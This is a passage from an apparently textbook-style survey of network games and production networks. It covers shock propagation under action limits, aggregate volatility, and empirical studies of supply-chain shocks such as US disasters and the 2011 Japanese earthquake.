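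A limit at zero works the same way under substitutes. In the line at δ = 0.6, the equilibrium is (1, 0, 1), and player 2 would choose −0.2 if negative actions were allowed. A small shock to player 1 therefore changes only player 1's action, and a shock to player 2 of less than 0.2 changes nobody's action. But if player 1's incentive falls by more than a third, player 2 becomes active and player 3 responds. Bramoullé and Kranton show that, in stable equilibria with substitutes, a path of unconstrained players is necessary for a shock to one player to reach another, and almost always sufficient.

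### Which player to hold fixed

An authority can also impose a limit as a policy. Parise and Ozdaglar consider an authority that can keep one player at the action the player would choose without any shocks, and ask which player it should pick to reduce the effect of shocks on the total.

If the authority fixes player k, player i's response to a unit shock to player j becomes

```
l_ij − l_ik l_kj / l_kk
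```

To see why, suppose the authority holds player k still by giving them a second shock. The original shock would move player k by l_kj, and each unit of the second shock moves player k by l_kk, so the second shock must be −l_kj/l_kk. It changes player i's action by l_ik times that amount. Fixing player 2 in the line reduces player 3's response to a shock to player 1 from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1 × 1/2 = 0, as with the limit of 4.

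This is a special case of their formula for games with several constraints. In the quadratic game, the matrix of responses is

```
L − LA′(ALA′)⁻¹AL
```

where A has one row for each binding constraint. The second term removes the effects that would have passed through the constrained players. The formula requires strong monotonicity and constraints that do not duplicate one another. Any player at an upper or lower limit must also strictly want to go past it. The line with a limit of 4 fails this last condition, because player 2 wants exactly 4. There is no single derivative there, since player 1 rises by 1 after a positive shock but falls by 1.5 after a negative one. For players held strictly at zero, *A variational inequality framework for network games* shows that we can simply delete them from the network before calculating the responses.

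Fixing player k reduces the response of the total by

```
v_k × (how far the shocks would have moved player k) / l_kk
```

With non-negative links and complements, fixing a player can weaken the effect of a shock on the others but never reverse it. If the authority knows the shocks, it fixes the player who gives the largest reduction. In the line, this is player 1 when only player 1 receives a positive shock. If the authority has to choose in advance and expects the same positive shock to everyone, it should fix player 2. The total then rises by 2 per unit of shock, compared with 4 if it fixes player 1 and 10 if it fixes no one.

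The player to fix is not necessarily the one with the most influence. The table shows the earlier hierarchy at α = 0.8 after a unit shock to every player.

| Player | Influence | Own response | Reduction in total if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.08 | 1 | 3.08 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.68 |
| C or D | 1 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Only B both receives shocks from others and passes them on, so fixing B prevents the most spread. When expected shocks are equal, the last column is the same measure Ballester and colleagues use to find the key player, although here the player stays in the network.

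Parise and Ozdaglar apply the idea to rumours in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Everyone starts with an opinion of 0, and rumours raise some people's initial opinions. An authority can keep one person's opinion at 0 and wants to minimise the sum of final opinions. Because the model is linear, their answer holds for rumours of any size, but it assumes the authority can fully control that person's opinion.

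### When a small shock causes a jump

Limits on actions can make the response to a shock uneven, but they do not cause jumps if the interaction is weak enough. *A variational inequality framework for network games* proves that, under its conditions for a unique equilibrium, the size of the response is at most a constant times the size of the shock, whether or not limits bind. Size means the square root of the sum of squares. In the line at α = 0.5, a constant of 3.41 works, the largest of the multipliers above. A similar bound covers changes in the network if actions have both upper and lower limits.

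Massai, Como and Fagnani (2019), in *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks*, study games of complements in which every action lies between zero and an upper limit. If the spectral radius of αG is below 1, the equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with the incentives. If the radius is exactly 1, some lists of incentives allow a continuum of equilibria, and a shock that moves the incentives across such a list can make the equilibrium jump from one end of the continuum to the other.

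In the line, the spectral radius of αG is 1 when α = 1/√2. Suppose nobody can choose more than 10 and every b_i is 0. Then any multiple of (1, √2, 1) within the limits is an equilibrium, from (0, 0, 0) up to about (7.07, 10, 7.07). If player 1's incentive is slightly negative, everyone chooses zero. If it is slightly positive, the players keep raising their choices in response to one another until player 2 reaches the limit, and the only equilibrium is close to (7.07, 10, 7.07). An arbitrarily small change in player 1's incentive, from negative to positive, therefore raises the total by about 24.

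Such lists of incentives are rare. In the line, a jump requires b_1 + √2 b_2 + b_3 = 0, which is impossible if every incentive is positive. An interaction strength of exactly 1/√2 is also unlikely. But Massai and colleagues show that the equilibrium can become extremely sensitive just below this threshold. If all incentives start at zero, a shock to player 1 has to reach about 0.29 to push player 2 to the limit when α = 0.7, but only about 0.004 when α = 0.707. The response is continuous in both cases, though in the second it would be hard to distinguish from a jump.

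The exact threshold is more relevant to banks that owe money only to one another. Each bank's payment replaces its action, with the bank's total debt as the upper limit. Its assets outside the group, minus its debts to non-financial creditors, replace b_i. If all other debts are within the group, every unit that one bank pays goes to another, so the spectral radius is 1.

In one of Massai and colleagues' examples, three banks owe 5, 3 and 2, and their net outside assets are 5, 2 and 2. A shock reduces these assets, with most of the loss falling on bank 2. Once the shock reaches about 6.5, bank 2 can no longer pay in full, but the other two still can. A shock of 9 brings the banks' combined net outside assets to zero. At that point, any money they pay only circulates among them, so each can pay if the others do. As the shock passes 9, the payments drop from about 5, 1.85 and 2 to about 4.4,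 0 and 0.

When the spectral radius exceeds 1, several separate equilibria can exist, and the outcome may depend on past shocks. One example is the line with α = 0.8, an upper limit of 10 and the same incentive b for everyone. If the players start at zero and b rises slowly from −1, repeated best responses keep them at zero until b becomes positive, then move them to about 8, 10 and 8. If b then falls, they stay active until it drops below about −1.08, when they return to zero.

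Sudden changes are more common when players have only two possible actions, because a small shock either leaves a player's choice unchanged or reverses it. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) shows that a change to one link or one player's threshold can affect nobody, or a number of players limited only by the size of the network. For example, if each person in a queue leaves only when the person ahead leaves, one departure at the front can empty the queue.

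## From individual shocks to aggregate volatility

Suppose now that every player receives a random shock ε_i with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the other players' shocks. The players see all the shocks before they choose. When no limit on actions binds, the equilibrium is still x = L(b + ε), and adding up the actions gives

```
total = Σ_i v_i b_i + Σ_i v_i ε_i
variance of the total = σ² Σ_i v_i²
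```

The variances add because the shocks are independent. The standalone incentives drop out because they are constants. The expected total is the same as without shocks, since positive and negative shocks of the same size have equal and opposite effects. (This changes when responses are not linear.)

In the line at α = 0.5, the influences are 3, 4 and 3, so the variance of the total is (9 + 16 + 9)σ² = 34σ². Without links it would be 3σ². The covariance matrix of the actions, σ²LL′, shows where the increase comes from:

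```
             3.5   4   2.5
LL′    =      4    6    4
             2.5   4   3.5
```

The diagonal entries sum to 13, so the individual actions vary more than the shocks. The other 21 comes from covariances, because the players' actions rise and fall together. Players 1 and 3 have independent shocks and no direct link, yet the correlation between their actions is 0.71.

With substitutes, the covariances can reduce the variance of the total. At δ = 0.4, the individual variances in the line add up to 6.7σ², more than double what they would be without links. But neighbours tend to move in opposite directions, so the covariances subtract 5.1σ². The variance of the total is 1.6σ², about half that for three unconnected players.

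### The multiplier and unequal influence

A sum of squares depends on the average of the numbers and on how unequal they are. For n players,

```
Σ_i v_i² = n × (average influence)² + n × var(v)
```

where var(v) is the variance of influence across players. In the line, the average influence is 10/3. The first term is 33.3 and the second only 0.7, so almost all of the volatility comes from the high average.

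Acemoglu and colleagues study networks in which every row of G sums to 1, so that each player responds to a weighted average. Every row of L then sums to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α). The influences therefore add up to n/(1 − α) in any such network, and the identity becomes

```
Σ_i v_i² = n/(1 − α)² + n × var(v)
```

The first term is a multiplier that depends only on the interaction strength. The shape of the network affects only the second term, which measures how unequally the network divides a fixed amount of influence.

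This second term is zero in a regular network, where the columns of G also sum to 1. Every player then has an influence of 1/(1 − α). Two examples are a ring, in which each player follows one other player, and a complete network, in which everyone follows the average of all the others. The total is equally volatile in both, even though the complete network has far more links.

The other extreme is a star in which everyone puts all their weight on player 1, the hub. In the version by Acemoglu and colleagues, the hub also puts all its weight on itself. With 100 players and α = 0.5, a unit shock to the hub raises the hub's own action by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and each of the other 99 actions by 1, so the hub's influence is 101. A shock to any other player affects only that player, so each of them has an influence of 1.

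The sum of squared influences is 101² + 99 = 10,300 in the star and 100 × 2² = 400 in a regular network. The standard deviation of the average action is σ times the square root of this sum, divided by 100, which is about 1.01σ in the star and 0.20σ in the regular network. For 100 unconnected players it would be 0.10σ. The multiplier doubles the standard deviation in both networks, and unequal influence in the star raises it about fivefold again.

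No network whose rows sum to 1 is more volatile than this star. Each influence is at least 1 and their sum is fixed, so the sum of squares is largest when one player has all the influence above that minimum. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an upper bound that they describe as tight for the star. Their bound is 20,200 here, almost twice the actual value, but the conclusion is still correct.

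Their version differs from the game used here in two ways. It multiplies each shock by α, which would halve both standard deviations at α = 0.5 and leave their ratio unchanged. It also links the hub to itself, which makes sense for an industry that uses its own product, but a player in the game is not their own neighbour. If the hub instead follows the average of the other 99 players, its influence falls to 67.3 and each other player's influence rises to 1.34. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.69σ, still more than three times that of the regular network.

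### When averaging does not remove shocks

Independent shocks nearly cancel out in the average of a large group of unconnected players, but they may not when the players are connected in a network. *Cascades in Networks and Aggregate Volatility*, an early paper by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2010), showed that the structure of a supply network determines whether aggregate volatility disappears as the number of sectors grows, and how quickly.

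When every row of G sums to 1, a short calculation shows what decides this. Let s be the largest influence divided by n. Then

```
s² ≤ Σ_i (v_i/n)² ≤ s/(1 − α)
```

The middle term, multiplied by σ², is the variance of the average. The first inequality holds because the sum includes s². The second holds because no v_i/n exceeds s and these terms add up to 1/(1 − α). The volatility of the average therefore disappears exactly when s goes to zero. It persists if some player's influence grows in proportion to the size of the group.

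The table shows the standard deviation of the average, in units of σ, at α = 0.5. The third column is for a network of separate stars. With 10,000 players, for example, this network has 100 stars of 100 players each.

| Players | One star | √n separate stars | Regular network | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

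In the single star, adding players does not reduce volatility, because each new player also follows the hub. In the separate stars, volatility disappears as players are added, but slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many players, compared with four times as many in a regular network. Real production networks lie between these extremes, and their position depends on how unequal the measured influences are.

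### Correlated shocks

Averaging can also fail because the shocks themselves are related, as when bad weather affects many farms at once. Let K be the covariance matrix of the shocks, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. The variance of the total is then

```
v′Kv = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j K_ij
```

If every shock has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the aggregate variance is σ²[(1 − r)Σ_i v_i² + r(Σ_i v_i)²]. For the line at α = 0.5, it rises from 34σ² with independent shocks to 67σ² at r = 0.5, and to 100σ² if everyone receives the same shock.

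Even a weak correlation between shocks matters in a large group. In the regular network of 100 players, a correlation of r = 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.20σ to 0.66σ. With a million players it is still 0.63σ, because averaging does not remove the part of the shocks that everyone shares. In the star of 100 players, the same correlation raises the standard deviation only from 1.01σ to 1.15σ. The shape of the network therefore makes less difference when shocks have a common cause.

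Correlation does not affect every measure of volatility in the same way. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study the sum of squared actions, whose random part is the sum of the individual variances. For a symmetric network, they split the shocks into eigenvector patterns, each with its multiplier of 1/(1 − αλ). The sum of the variances is therefore

```
Σ_k Var(e_k′ε) / (1 − αλ_k)²
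```

where e_k is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_k is its eigenvalue.

One of their examples is a circle of 14 players. If the links have weight 1 and α = 0.4, a shock common to everyone has a multiplier of 5, while shocks that alternate in sign around the circle have a multiplier of 0.56. For substitutes with δ = 0.4, the common shock has a multiplier of 0.56 and the alternating shocks have a multiplier of 5.

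The next table compares the sum of the variances with the variance of the total in the line. Each player's shock has variance σ², and the entries are in units of σ².

| Shocks | α = 0.5, sum of variances | α = 0.5, variance of total | δ = 0.4, sum of variances | δ = 0.4, variance of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13 | 34 | 6.71 | 1.64 |
| Same for everyone | 34 | 100 | 1.64 | 4.24 |
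| Opposite for neighbours | 2 | 4 | 15.48 | 2.16 |

With complements, a common shock makes both the total and individual actions more volatile than in the other two cases. With substitutes, it produces the most volatile total but the least volatile individual actions. Opposite shocks to neighbours make individual actions swing widely, but much of this movement cancels in the total.

### Which player contributes most to volatility

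If the shocks are independent, player i contributes v_i²σ² to the variance of the total. The player with the most influence therefore also contributes the most to this variance. Other measures of volatility can point to someone else. Damonte, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Interventions for Volatility Reduction in Network Systems*, bring several of them into one formula. They define Q-volatility as

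```
Φ_Q = E[(x − E[x])′ Q (x − E[x])]
```

where E denotes an expected value and Q is a symmetric matrix that is positive semi-definite, so that Φ_Q is never negative. The choice of Q determines which movements count. Substituting x − E[x] = Lε gives the trace of L′QLK, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For independent shocks with variances σ_i², K is diagonal and the formula becomes

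```
Φ_Q = Σ_i π_i² σ_i²,   where π_i² = (L′QL)_ii
```

Damonte and colleagues call π_i the Q-target centrality of player i. Its square is the amount by which Q-volatility rises when the variance of player i's shock rises by 1. They discuss three main cases:

| What Q-volatility measures | Q | π_i² |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the individual variances | I | Σ_j l_ji² |
| n times the variance of the average | J | v_i²/n |
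| Dispersion around the average | I − J | Σ_j l_ji² − v_i²/n |

Every entry of J is 1/n. The first measure is the sum of the other two, since any movement of the actions consists of a change in their average and changes relative to it. For the second measure, π_i is proportional to influence. For the third, π_i is proportional to the standard deviation of column i of L, which Acemoglu and colleagues call concentration centrality. This centrality is high when a shock to player i moves some players much more than others.

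In opinion dynamics, if everyone would agree without the shocks, the third measure measures how much polarisation the shocks create. Shocks to one player may create none. For example, suppose one person has a fixed opinion of their own and everyone else averages their neighbours' opinions. If that person's influence reaches everyone, a shock to them eventually moves everyone's opinion by the same amount.

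Damonte and colleagues illustrate the three measures with six players. Players 1, 2 and 3 form the line at α = 0.5, but player 3 also responds to player 4 with a strength of 1/2. Players 4, 5 and 6 each respond to the other two with a strength of 1/3, and none of them responds to the line. Shocks can therefore pass from players 4, 5 and 6 to the line but not back. The last three columns give π_i².

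| Player | Influence | Sum of variances | n × variance of average | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 5.34 | 4.59 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 6, each | 4.13 | 3.87 | 2.84 | 1.03 |

Player 4 matters most for the average, because a shock to player 4 reaches all six players. A unit shock changes their actions by 0.375, 0.75, 1.125, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Since everyone moves in the same direction, player 4 contributes the least to dispersion. A unit shock to player 2 changes the first three actions by 1, 2 and 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Player 2 therefore ranks first for both dispersion and the sum of variances.

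When all shocks have variance σ², player 2 ranks first on two of the three measures. If the variance of player 1's shock is instead 1.7σ², player 1 contributes 5.95σ² to the sum of variances and 3.4σ² to dispersion. A different player then ranks first on each measure: player 2 for the sum of variances, player 4 for the average and player 1 for dispersion.

The hub of a star can also rank first for the sum of variances and last for dispersion. In a second example by Damonte and colleagues, the hub follows the average of the other players, and they all follow the hub. With 100 players and α = 0.5, π_i² for the sum of variances is 45.8 for the hub and 1.01 for each of the others. For dispersion, the values are 0.44 and 0.99. Shocks to the hub are therefore the main concern for someone who wants a stable average, but shocks to the other players matter more to someone who wants the players to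 stay close together. How to divide a limited budget among the players is a separate problem.

Volatility can raise or lower expected welfare, depending on the game. In the basic game, the total equilibrium payoff is half the sum of squared actions, so greater variance raises its expected value. In the line at α = 0.5, independent shocks raise the expected total payoff from 17 to 17 + 6.5σ². The players gain because they see the shocks and do more when the action is worth more. Galeotti and colleagues describe a game of local public goods in which total payoff falls as the sum of squared actions rises, so the same variance lowers expected welfare.

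### When new shocks arrive before old ones have settled

All the variances so far assume that players finish adjusting to one set of shocks before the next arrives. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, drop this assumption in a model of firms that buy inputs from one another. In the notation used here, each period brings new shocks and one more round of responses:

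```
x_t = b + αG x_(t−1) + ε_t
```

In a regular network, the total's deviation from its mean, y_t, follows y_t = αy_(t−1) + Σ_i ε_it. The variance of the change from one period to the next is 2nσ²/(1 + α). If the effects of each set of shocks settled before the next set arrived, the variance would be 2nσ²/(1 − α)², which is six times as large at α = 0.5. The total moves less abruptly when shocks overlap because each shock's effect is spread over time.

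Overlap reduces the risk of large falls even more. If the shocks are normally distributed, a fall of at least two standard deviations, measured with full adjustment, would occur in about 2.3 per cent of periods with full adjustment but only about once in two million periods with overlap.

Mandel and Veetil also simulated a reconstructed network of US firms and found that overlap reduced the volatility of output growth by about an order of magnitude. They conclude that shocks to individual firms may explain only a small part of the economy's fluctuations. This depends on how quickly firms adjust compared with how often new shocks arrive, which the equilibrium formula leaves out.

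Some earlier models led to the opposite conclusion, that slow adjustment amplifies volatility. Mandel and Veetil give two reasons for the difference. Markets in those models did not always clear, so unsold goods could accumulate, and the researchers who used those models measured the volatility of output levels rather than of growth. The regular network shows why the second point matters. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, shocks take longer to die out and the variance of the level rises from 1.33nσ² to 5.26nσ², but the variance of the change falls from 1.33nσ² to 1.05nσ².

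The reduction also depends on the effects of shocks keeping the same sign as they fade. Mandel and Veetil note that overlap would amplify changes in output if the slowest-fading pattern in their model alternated in sign. Strategic substitutes produce this alternation. In a regular network with δ = 0.5, a rise in the total in one period lowers it in the next, and the variance of the change is 4.5 times as large with overlap as with full adjustment.

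## Production networks: the same equations with measured links

In most network games, nobody can observe the weights g_ij directly. Industries are an exception, because national statistical offices tabulate how much each industry spends on every other industry's products. Economists have used these tables to study whether a shock to one industry or firm can move a whole economy.

### From spending shares to a linear system

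In their 2015 chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues derive the linear equations from a model of production in the tradition of Long and Plosser (1983). Each of n industries combines labour with the products of other industries, and its output is

```
X_i = k_i e^(ε_i) h_i^(1−α) × (Π_j X_ij^(g_ij))^α
```

Here h_i is labour, X_ij is the amount of product j that industry i uses, ε_i is a productivity shock and k_i is a constant. This is a Cobb–Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The interaction strength α is now the share of purchased inputs in an industry's costs, and g_ij is product j's share of those purchases, so each row of G sums to 1. Consumers supply a fixed amount of labour and divide their income equally among the products.

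With this technology, firms that take prices as given always spend the same fraction of their revenue on each input. If steel becomes dearer, carmakers buy less of it but spend as much on it as before. Industry i therefore sells 1/n of national income to consumers and a fixed fraction of industry j's revenue, αg_ji, to industry j. Measured as a fraction of GDP, its sales are

```
s_i = 1/n + α Σ_j g_ji s_j,   so   s_i = v_i/n
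```

where v_i is the industry's influence, the column sum of the Leontief matrix. Productivity does not appear in this equation. Since no industry's share of spending changes, each industry employs a fixed amount of labour and receives a fixed fraction of each supplier's output. If steel output falls by 1 per cent, every user of steel gets 1 per cent less. Substituting these fixed fractions into the production function, taking logarithms and choosing k_i to remove the constants gives

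```
x_i = ε_i + α Σ_j g_ij x_j,   where x_i = log X_i
log GDP = (1/n) Σ_i x_i = Σ_i (v_i/n) ε_i
```

The first line is the best response of the quadratic game with b_i = 0. (As in their game, the chapter's version also multiplies each shock by α.)

Suppose the three players in the line are industries and α = 0.5. Industries 1 and 3 buy inputs only from industry 2, which buys half of its inputs from each of them. If productivity in industry 2 falls by 3 per cent, the three outputs fall by about 2, 4 and 2 per cent, and GDP falls by 2.67 per cent. The same shock to industry 1 lowers GDP by 1.67 per cent. Industry 2's sales are 8/9 of GDP and industry 1's are 5/9. These fractions are also the percentages by which GDP falls when productivity in each industry falls by 1 per cent.

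Each firm in these industries is too small to affect prices, and none chooses its output in response to what another firm does, so the industries are not playing a game. Industry 1 produces less after a shock to industry 2 because it receives fewer inputs. The outcome is a market equilibrium, which shares only the mathematics of propagation with the Nash equilibrium. The welfare results for the game do not apply here, because without taxes, monopolies or other distortions, this market equilibrium is already efficient, and a planner could not raise everyone's payoff by coordinating their choices.

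A productivity shock travels only downstream, from suppliers to customers. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012), which uses the same model, explains why a shock to an industry doesn't affect its suppliers. A less productive industry makes less, so it needs fewer inputs, but its price also rises, which makes it worth using more inputs per unit. Under Cobb–Douglas the two effects cancel. A change in what consumers buy travels upstream. If they spend more on cars, carmakers spend more on steel, and steelmakers spend more on ore.

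### Unequal suppliers and shared suppliers

In their 2012 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues respond to the "diversification argument", made by Robert Lucas and others, that independent shocks to n sectors average out and leave aggregate volatility proportional to 1/√n. This does not hold in a star network, and they ask how far an economy can be from a star and still have sizeable volatility.

They define the degree of industry i, d_i, as the sum of column i of G, which measures how much other industries rely on it directly. The second-order degree, q_i, is the sum of column i of G². It is high for an industry that supplies other important suppliers. Influence adds up chains of every length, so

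```
v_i = 1 + α d_i + α² q_i + …
```

No term is negative, so each one alone gives a lower bound on the standard deviation of log GDP when every shock has standard deviation σ:

```
(ασ/n) √(Σ_i d_i²)   and   (α²σ/n) √(Σ_i q_i²)
```

The first bound is high when a few industries supply a large part of every industry's inputs. The second can be high even when the first is not, as one of the paper's examples shows. Take two economies, each with 100 industries, of which ten are suppliers with a degree of 10. In the first economy, each supplier serves itself and nine customers that supply no other industry. In the second, one supplier serves itself and the nine other suppliers, and each of those nine serves ten of the remaining industries. The degrees are the same in both economies, but at α = 0.5 the standard deviation of log GDP is 0.36σ in the first and 0.60σ in the second, because every supply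 chain in the second leads back to one supplier. With 10,000 industries and 100 suppliers of degree 100, the figures are 0.10σ and 0.51σ.

Acemoglu and colleagues connect shared suppliers to the US car industry. In late 2008 Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked the Senate to support Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler because the three companies had many suppliers and dealers in common. In the model, a shock to one of those suppliers would hit all three companies. Mulally feared that a rival's collapse would ruin the suppliers and then Ford. For that to happen, the shock would have to travel upstream from a carmaker to its suppliers, which the Cobb–Douglas model rules out for productivity shocks.

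The paper also gives a partial converse. If no industry's degree grows without limit as n rises, and purchased inputs are not too large a share of costs, volatility falls in proportion to 1/√n. This holds whether or not the input–output table is mostly zeros, contrary to a conjecture by Horvath (1998).

### What the US tables imply

To apply the bounds, Acemoglu and colleagues used seven detailed US input–output tables from 1972 to 2002, each with 417 to 529 sectors. Purchased inputs made up 55 per cent of the value of output on average, and most sectors were fairly close to this average. Sectors varied far more in their importance as suppliers, and those with the highest degrees in 2002 included wholesale trade, real estate, electric power and steel mills.

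The distribution of degrees has a heavy tail. Among the top fifth of sectors, the fraction with a degree above k falls roughly in proportion to k^(−β), with β = 1.38 on average. The exponent for second-order degrees, ζ, is 1.18. A lower exponent means that the largest suppliers are larger relative to the rest. The largest degree among n sectors grows roughly like n^(1/β). Dividing this by n, as in the first bound, shows that volatility cannot fall much faster than n^(−(β−1)/β).

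| Basis | Exponent | Volatility after a tenfold rise in n |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification argument | – | falls by 68% |
| Direct supply | β = 1.38 | falls by at most about 47% |
| Supply to other suppliers | ζ = 1.18 | falls by at most about 30% |

The last row uses a decay rate of n^(−0.15), compared with n^(−0.28) in the row above and n^(−0.5) in the first. These rates are imprecise because each year's estimate of ζ uses only about 100 sectors and has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.20. If ζ were 1.34 instead of 1.18, the rate would be n^(−0.25) instead of n^(−0.15).

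A comparison that needs no extrapolation supports the same conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the square root of the sum of sectors' squared shares of total sales, which is proportional to volatility. In 1972 this was 0.139 with 84 broad sectors and 0.098 with 483 narrower ones, a fall of 29 per cent, compared with the 58 per cent that the diversification argument predicts. The value for 483 sectors is also about twice what it would be if all sectors were the same size.

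The paper's best-known calculation is more speculative. Productivity in 459 US manufacturing industries had an average standard deviation of 5.8 per cent a year. Manufacturing is about a fifth of GDP, so the whole economy would have about 2,295 comparable industries. Dividing 5.8 per cent by √2,295 gives an aggregate volatility of 0.1 per cent, while dividing by 2,295^0.15 gives 1.8 per cent, close to the 2 per cent observed for US GDP. Acemoglu and colleagues call these calculations "merely suggestive".

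This calculation calls for caution because it implicitly sets the constant of proportionality to 1, while the bound determines only how fast volatility can fall, not its level. With a constant of 1, the sum-of-squares measure for 483 sectors would be 0.40, about four times the measured 0.098. If we start from the measured value and apply the same decay rate, the predicted volatility for 2,295 industries is about 0.45 per cent. It rises to about 1 per cent if we divide sales by GDP instead of by total sales, as the formula for log GDP above requires. Shocks to industries would then account for a substantial part of aggregate volatility, but not nearly all of it.

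Both versions also assume that each year's shocks work through the economy before the next ones arrive. If shocks overlap, as in the simulations by Mandel and Veetil, both figures would be smaller.

### Large firms without links

Sizeable volatility does not require a network at all. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, starts with an economy of "islands", in which N firms neither buy from one another nor affect one another in any other way. If every firm's growth rate has standard deviation σ, then

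```
standard deviation of GDP growth = σh,   where h = √(Σ_i (S_i/Y)²)
```

S_i is firm i's output and Y is GDP. With a million equal firms and σ = 12 per cent, GDP volatility is 0.012 per cent. But firm sizes in the United States follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, a pattern called Zipf's law. A million firms drawn from such a distribution typically have h = 12 per cent, which gives a GDP volatility of 1.4 per cent.

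The same reasoning applies to firm sizes as to the degrees of suppliers. If ζ, now the exponent for firm size, is between 1 and 2, volatility and the largest firm's share of GDP both shrink like N^(−(1−1/ζ)). At ζ = 1, volatility falls only like 1/ln N. Above 2, it falls at the usual rate of 1/√N.

The argument also depends on large firms being about as volatile as small ones. If a company consisted of independent shops, its growth rate would be steadier the more shops it had. Gabaix cites evidence that volatility declines only slowly with size among listed US firms: a firm 64 times as large is about half as volatile, whereas full diversification would make it one eighth as volatile.

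For a more realistic estimate, Gabaix adds links between firms and weights each firm's shock by its sales divided by GDP. For the United States in 2008, h was 5.3 per cent, so firm volatility of 12 per cent makes aggregate productivity volatility about 0.63 per cent. Gabaix then multiplies this by 2.6, because labour and capital also respond to productivity, and gets a GDP volatility of 1.7 per cent. The multiplier is the average of 1.5, 1.8 and 4.5, which come from models that differ in which inputs can adjust. Depending on the model, GDP volatility could easily be 1 per cent or almost 3 per cent.

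Gabaix also tested the idea on the 100 largest US firms, whose sales averaged 29 per cent of GDP. He took each firm's growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average across large firms, weighted the difference by the firm's size and added up the results. This sum, the "granular residual", explains about a third of the variation in GDP growth. But it is hard to separate shocks that begin in large firms from economy-wide shocks that affect large firms more. Subtracting an average removes a common shock only if the shock affects all the firms equally. To address this, Gabaix also controlled for industry and firm size. The result held, but he acknowledges that the problem has no general solution.

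In both Gabaix's model and the 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a few very large units keep shocks from averaging out. Gabaix takes the sizes of these units as given, while Acemoglu and colleagues derive them from who supplies whom. In their model, the network also determines which industries rise and fall together, whereas in Gabaix's island economy each firm's output moves independently.

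### Natural disasters as a test

None of these calculations shows a shock moving from one firm to another. To observe this, researchers need a shock that clearly starts in one place, and a natural disaster is a good candidate.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion of damage. US accounting rules require listed firms to name any customer that buys more than 10 per cent of their sales, and they used these disclosures to build a network with 2,051 customer firms. They counted a supplier as hit if a disaster struck the county of its headquarters. They left out suppliers and customers within 300 miles of each other to avoid confusing a supply disruption with direct damage.

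Sales growth at the suppliers fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. A year after the disaster, their customers' sales growth was 3.1 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 1.9 points lower with the strictest controls for state and industry. The customers' sales growth showed no such effect when the two firms were not trading at the time, so it is unlikely that the disasters simply reduced demand for both firms' products.

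These effects are much larger than the Cobb–Douglas model predicts. The suppliers in the sample account for about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs, so in the model a 4.5 per cent fall in a supplier's output reduces the customer's output by 2.5 per cent of that, or about 0.1 per cent. The losses occurred mainly when the supplier made something hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat measured by whether it sold differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. A carmaker that cannot get one type of chip may have to stop the whole line, however little the chip costs. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that each dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales among customers. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, so part of the shock travelled upstream.

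The US data contain only a firm's largest customers. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a far more complete network to study the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011. A credit-reporting agency had recorded the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all those with more than five employees. About 20,000 of the firms were in the disaster area. Carvalho and colleagues grouped firms elsewhere by their number of links from this area, and compared their sales growth in the following year with that of firms at least five links away. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

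| Links from the disaster area | Downstream (customers) | Upstream (suppliers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

The groups had not differed significantly in the year before the earthquake. The pattern remained when Carvalho and colleagues looked only at western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power shortages. It disappeared when they replaced the real network with a random one in which each firm kept the same number of customers. Among firms with a single plant, which could not have had a damaged factory elsewhere, the effect on direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points.

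As in the linear model, the effect fades with distance. It fades more slowly than it would along a single chain with α = 0.55, where it would fall by almost half at each link. This may be because many chains can connect a firm two links away to the disaster area. The upstream effects are harder to reconcile with Cobb–Douglas, so Carvalho and colleagues used a more flexible production function and estimated how easily firms substitute one input for another. They found that purchased inputs can replace one another to some extent but are poor substitutes for labour and capital.

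With these estimates, their model implies that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. A change of this size would be hard to detect in the GDP data alone, since Japan's growth rate had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the preceding decade.

Both studies follow shocks from firm to firm. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) instead examined how several types of shock spread between US industries.

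### If sales are enough, why measure the network?

A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 seems to make the network unnecessary. In an efficient economy, the effect of a small productivity shock on aggregate productivity is

```
(sales of the firm or industry / GDP) × (its productivity shock)
```

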